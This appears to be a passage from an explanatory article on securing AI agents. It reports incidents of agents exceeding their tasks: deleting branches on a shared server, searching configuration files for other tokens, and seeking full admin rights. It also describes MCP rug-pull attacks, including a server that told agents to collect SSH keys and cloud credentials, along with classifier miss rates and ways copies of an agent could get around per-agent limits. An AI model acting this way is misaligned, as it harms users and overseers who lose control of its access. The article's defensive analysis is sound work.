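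When a person approves a tool, the gap can last for months. A user approves a tool after reading its description, but the MCP server can later send a different description under the same name, which researchers call a rug pull. *ChainWatch* (2026) notes that MCP clients have no built-in way to detect the change. It also notes that the specification doesn't require a log of tool calls, so an investigator may find no trace of the change.

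In August 2026, *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) reported that attackers were using public GitHub pull requests to spread an MCP server called `productivity-suite`, which offered to format and summarise text. The server did nothing suspicious for the first three tool calls. It then changed the instructions it returned, telling the agent to look for SSH keys, Amazon cloud credentials, command history and Kubernetes configuration files. Anyone who read the descriptions at installation, or tried the server once or twice, would have seen a harmless text tool.

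Configuration files can also change after approval. According to Practical DevSecOps' *What is a Rug Pull Attack in MCP?*, the code editor Cursor used to ask for approval of a configuration entry only the first time. It then ran the entry's command each time the user opened the project, even if someone had since replaced that command.

### What pinning and rechecking cost

A company can close parts of the gap, but each method makes the agent slower or its information older:

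| Remedy | Change it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pin a package or skill to one hash | Any edit to the file | Fixes wait for a new review |
| Compare a tool description's hash before each use | Any edit to the description | Someone has to review harmless rewording |
| Inspect each page or result as it arrives | New hostile text | Seconds per check, and more false alarms |
| Save a page and work from the copy | Edits between visits | Prices or ticket details may be out of date |
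| Join the check and the action in one step | Most edits made during the gap | Someone has to build the combined step |

*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* recommends that clients pin each approved tool description by recording its hash, and ask the user to approve the description again if it changes. Comparing hashes takes almost no time. The paper also recommends identifying each tool by its server as well as its name, so that a hostile server can't offer its own `read_file` and receive calls meant for the built-in one. Companies can pin descriptions without waiting for the protocol to change, since the scanner MCP-Scan already enforces pinning, according to *MCP-DPT* (2026).

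Reviewing the changes that the hashes flag takes the most work. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* gives the example of a routine update in which the maintainer rewords three descriptions, and the hashes change just as they would in an attack. The article suggests sending changes that come with a new version number to an approval queue, and alerting the security team at once if a description changes without one. This is a sensible way to sort the work, but an attacker who runs the server can also raise the version number, so someone still has to read the changes in the queue. The harness should keep the tool switched off until they have.

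The code behind a description can also change while the description still matches. *MCP-38* (2026) lists other forms of rug pull in which the operator moves the service to a different address, adds a backdoor behind the same interface or includes a malicious dependency. Dana's company can't hash the code on the error-tracking company's machines, so it has to rely on narrow credentials for that server.

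Lilienthal and Hong tested remedies for the shorter gaps between an agent's steps. Combining two tool calls into one operation cut the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, which leaves much less time for an attack but doesn't remove the gap. Their monitor detected at most 25% of risky pairs of calls, and all the defences together reduced the share of runs with a gap from 12% to 8%. The tests used GPT-4o, and the monitor judged each pair from the tools' descriptions alone, without the user's request.

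For an important action, it's safer to let the receiving service do the last check. The holding area does this when it compares hashes immediately before merging a change. A booking service could accept a payment only if the price hasn't changed since the agent read it. This works only where the service supports it, and the agent has to redo part of the task if the price has changed.

### Code that first exists during the task

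The coding agent might write a short script that generates 300 invoices with different date formats to reproduce the invoice crash, then run it, read the errors and delete the script. An AI-BOM can list the Python interpreter that ran the script, but not the script itself, which didn't exist when the company made the inventory. The company can forbid such code, confine it or assess it when the agent writes it.

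Forbidding an agent from running new code means replacing open-ended tools with narrow ones. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, recommends giving an agent a fixed database query with blanks to fill in instead of letting it write its own. That suits a support agent that looks up orders, but not a coding agent, which has to run new code to test its own fixes.

A ban is also easy to undo by accident, because an agent allowed to run Python can run almost anything. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command line had created a rule that let shell commands run without an approval prompt, and many of those rules covered a whole interpreter. Anthropic's automatic approval system, auto mode, does not apply these broad rules.

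Confinement has the advantage that nobody needs to understand the code. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring, and anything that needs the network or the host machine weakens the isolation.

Auto mode takes the third approach. Before a command runs, a language model called the classifier judges what the command would do. If the command runs a script the agent wrote, the classifier examines the script. If the script assembles a command from pieces, the classifier tries to work out the finished command. The classifier skips ordinary edits to project files because people can review those later through version control.

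Assessing artifacts is worthwhile because agents often don't do it themselves. In Schmotz and colleagues' tests, ambiguous instructions hidden in a skill's script worked 71.8% of the time, compared with 53.8% for those in the skill's text, often because the agent ran the script without reading it. But if a script downloads its next part from the internet, that part may not exist yet when the classifier assesses the script. The coding agent should therefore be confined by default, with assessment for any code that needs to run outside the sandbox.

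### Two hundred checks in one task

Checking every action makes mistakes add up. Suppose a check wrongly blocks a fraction *f* of legitimate actions, and a task contains *n* of them. If each mistake is independent, the chance of at least one false stop is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With *f* = 0.5% and *n* = 200, this is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Longer tasks do worse, and a check has to be very accurate before they finish undisturbed:

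| Legitimate actions in the task | Chance of a false stop at 0.5% | Chance at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 1% |
| 200 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |

In practice, false stops aren't independent, because a rule that wrongly blocks one test command will probably block the next one too. Fewer than 63% of tasks will therefore have a false stop, but the average is still one per 200 actions.

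Loosening the rule reduces false stops and lets more harmful actions through. Anthropic published figures for both sides of this trade. Auto mode first applies a fast filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter objects, the classifier looks again and reasons about the action at greater length:

| Set-up | False stops expected in 200 legitimate actions | Unauthorised actions missed | Simulated data thefts missed |
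|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 17 | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second look | 0.8 | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false stops, but it more than doubles the share of unauthorised actions that get through, to 17%. That figure comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Misses add up over a task, as false stops do. If an agent attempts three unauthorised actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%, compared with 19% for the fast filter alone.

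How strict the rule should be depends on how much a false stop disrupts the task. If every false stop ended the task, few people would tolerate a rate of even 0.4%. In auto mode, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for another way, so a false stop usually leads to one retry. A hijacked agent can also retry, so the harness hands control to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. With the fast filter alone, a legitimate 200-action task would run into 17 false stops on average, close to the session limit.

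An outside test gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios that varied in how clearly the user stated the request and how much damage the action could do. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the user's authority, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so these aren't everyday rates, but they fit Anthropic's own diagnosis that the classifier usually recognises a dangerous action but misjudges whether the user's words cover it.

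Human approval also becomes less reliable with repetition. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People may be more careful with their own code than in a test environment, and Anthropic has an interest in the result.

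### Drift from the task

An agent can exceed its task even when no attacker is involved. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server as well as the user's own. In another, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. More recently, an agent assigned to set up read-only billing access tried to get a role with full administrative control.

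Injection detectors can't help with these cases, because there is no injected text. A permission check helps only if the policy is narrower than the user's own rights. The remaining option is to compare each action with what the user asked for, which auto mode's classifier tries to do. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. Leaving out the results protects the classifier from any injected text they contain.

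The classifier loses information as a result. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a search result from one it invented. Anthropic accepts this limitation and reports that adding the missing text made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions.

Delegation makes drift harder to see. When an agent starts a second agent to do a task, the second agent treats the task as its user's request, so everything it does to complete the task looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task at the handoff, while it is still clear that an agent chose it. When the work comes back, auto mode also checks the second agent's history in case something hijacked that agent during the task, but it only adds a warning if it finds a problem.

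### When many permitted actions add up to harm

Limits for one agent may not work for a group. Suppose each coding agent may search the crash reports 20 times. If the decision point counts searches per agent, and an agent starts 25 copies of itself, the copies can make 500 searches. Counting searches per ticket restores the limit for that ticket. But 25 agents on 25 separate tickets could still copy most of the crash reports without any agent breaking a rule. A limit for the whole company would stop legitimate work on a busy day.

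Two changes can each be right for the code the agent read but cause a fault when merged. For example, one agent might remove a date check from the invoice export because the import already performs it, while another removes the check from the import because the export performs it. The merged product then has no date check. Testing every change on top of those already merged would catch this, provided that a test covers bad dates.

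A monitor such as AEGIS can correlate what different agents do, but it needs a description of the pattern to look for. Tool chaining can also do harm when each call is permitted, and *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes attacks built entirely from legitimate tools. As the number of agents grows, the possible combinations increase much faster than anyone can review them.

### Does zero trust need extending?

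Vendors and analysts disagree about whether zero trust covers all this. In Help Net Security's *Zero trust AI agents demand a different kind of security*, Chris Webber argues that the principles of zero trust need to change. He says verification has generally meant separate points of authentication, least privilege has to govern groups of agents, and "assume breach" should include agents that drift from their objective. Webber offers no data, and he is vice president of product marketing at Teleport, which sells the controlled runtimes he recommends.

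The information and security chief of Cato Networks, which sells network security, makes a related case in TechRadar's *Why 'never trust, always verify - repeatably' security strategy for AI Agents, starts after login*. He argues that a login shows the company recognises an agent, but not whether the agent's next action is safe. He wants security teams to inspect agents' work from a point within the network.

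The research firm Gartner holds that AI agents don't change zero trust's core principles. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, Gartner's advice includes checking every tool call and adjusting an agent's permissions as its behaviour changes. Gartner may have a stake in this view because it sells advice to companies that have already invested in zero trust programmes. Brett Smith, a software developer at the analytics company SAS, has a less obvious stake in the question. He told ReversingLabs that the fundamentals still apply: clean incoming data, grant minimal permissions and validate outputs.

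Resilient Cyber takes a middle position, arguing that the principles still hold but require something very different in practice. Its author belongs to the OWASP group that promotes least agency, so he too has a stake in how the field describes the problem.

NIST's text supports Gartner on most of this. SP 800-207 already calls for a decision on each request and fresh checks during a session, and it allows policies to take behaviour into account. Webber's complaint about one-time authentication accurately describes what many companies do, but not the standard. The two sides also recommend mostly the same controls.

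The case for extending zero trust is stronger when it comes to judging the purpose of an agent's actions. When the coding agent edits the invoice export, the policy engine receives the same permitted request whether the edit fixes the date or leaks the invoices. To tell these apart, the engine would need reliable evidence of what the user wanted and what the new code does. A company can feed such evidence into a zero trust architecture without changing its principles, but following those principles doesn't produce the evidence, and the 17% and 81% miss rates suggest that nobody can yet produce it reliably.

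### What better engineering can change

Several of these problems come from missing features. MCP could identify a tool by its server, name and hash, and could require a log of calls. Package managers have pinned hashes for years, and phones already prompt users again when an app update needs new permissions. Harnesses could rerun a skill's tests whenever the company changes the model, and decision points could count actions across a group of agents. More accurate classifiers would reduce both false stops and misses.

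Other problems remain however good the tools become. If an agent chooses its next step after reading the last result, nobody can review that step before the task starts. If the user asks for an outcome without listing the steps, a person or a system has to infer which steps the user would accept, and will sometimes get it wrong. Attacks succeed less often against stronger models, but in Dziemian and colleagues' competition the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, even for the most resistant models.

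A company can avoid much of this by fixing the agent's steps in advance, as CaMeL does. Schmotz and colleagues point out that skills undermine this defence, because a skill is meant to give the agent new instructions while it works, so a fixed workflow would have to exclude skills or include their steps from the start. Fixed steps would suit a monthly invoice run, which follows the same path every time, but not the bug ticket, because nobody can list the lines to change until someone has found the bug.
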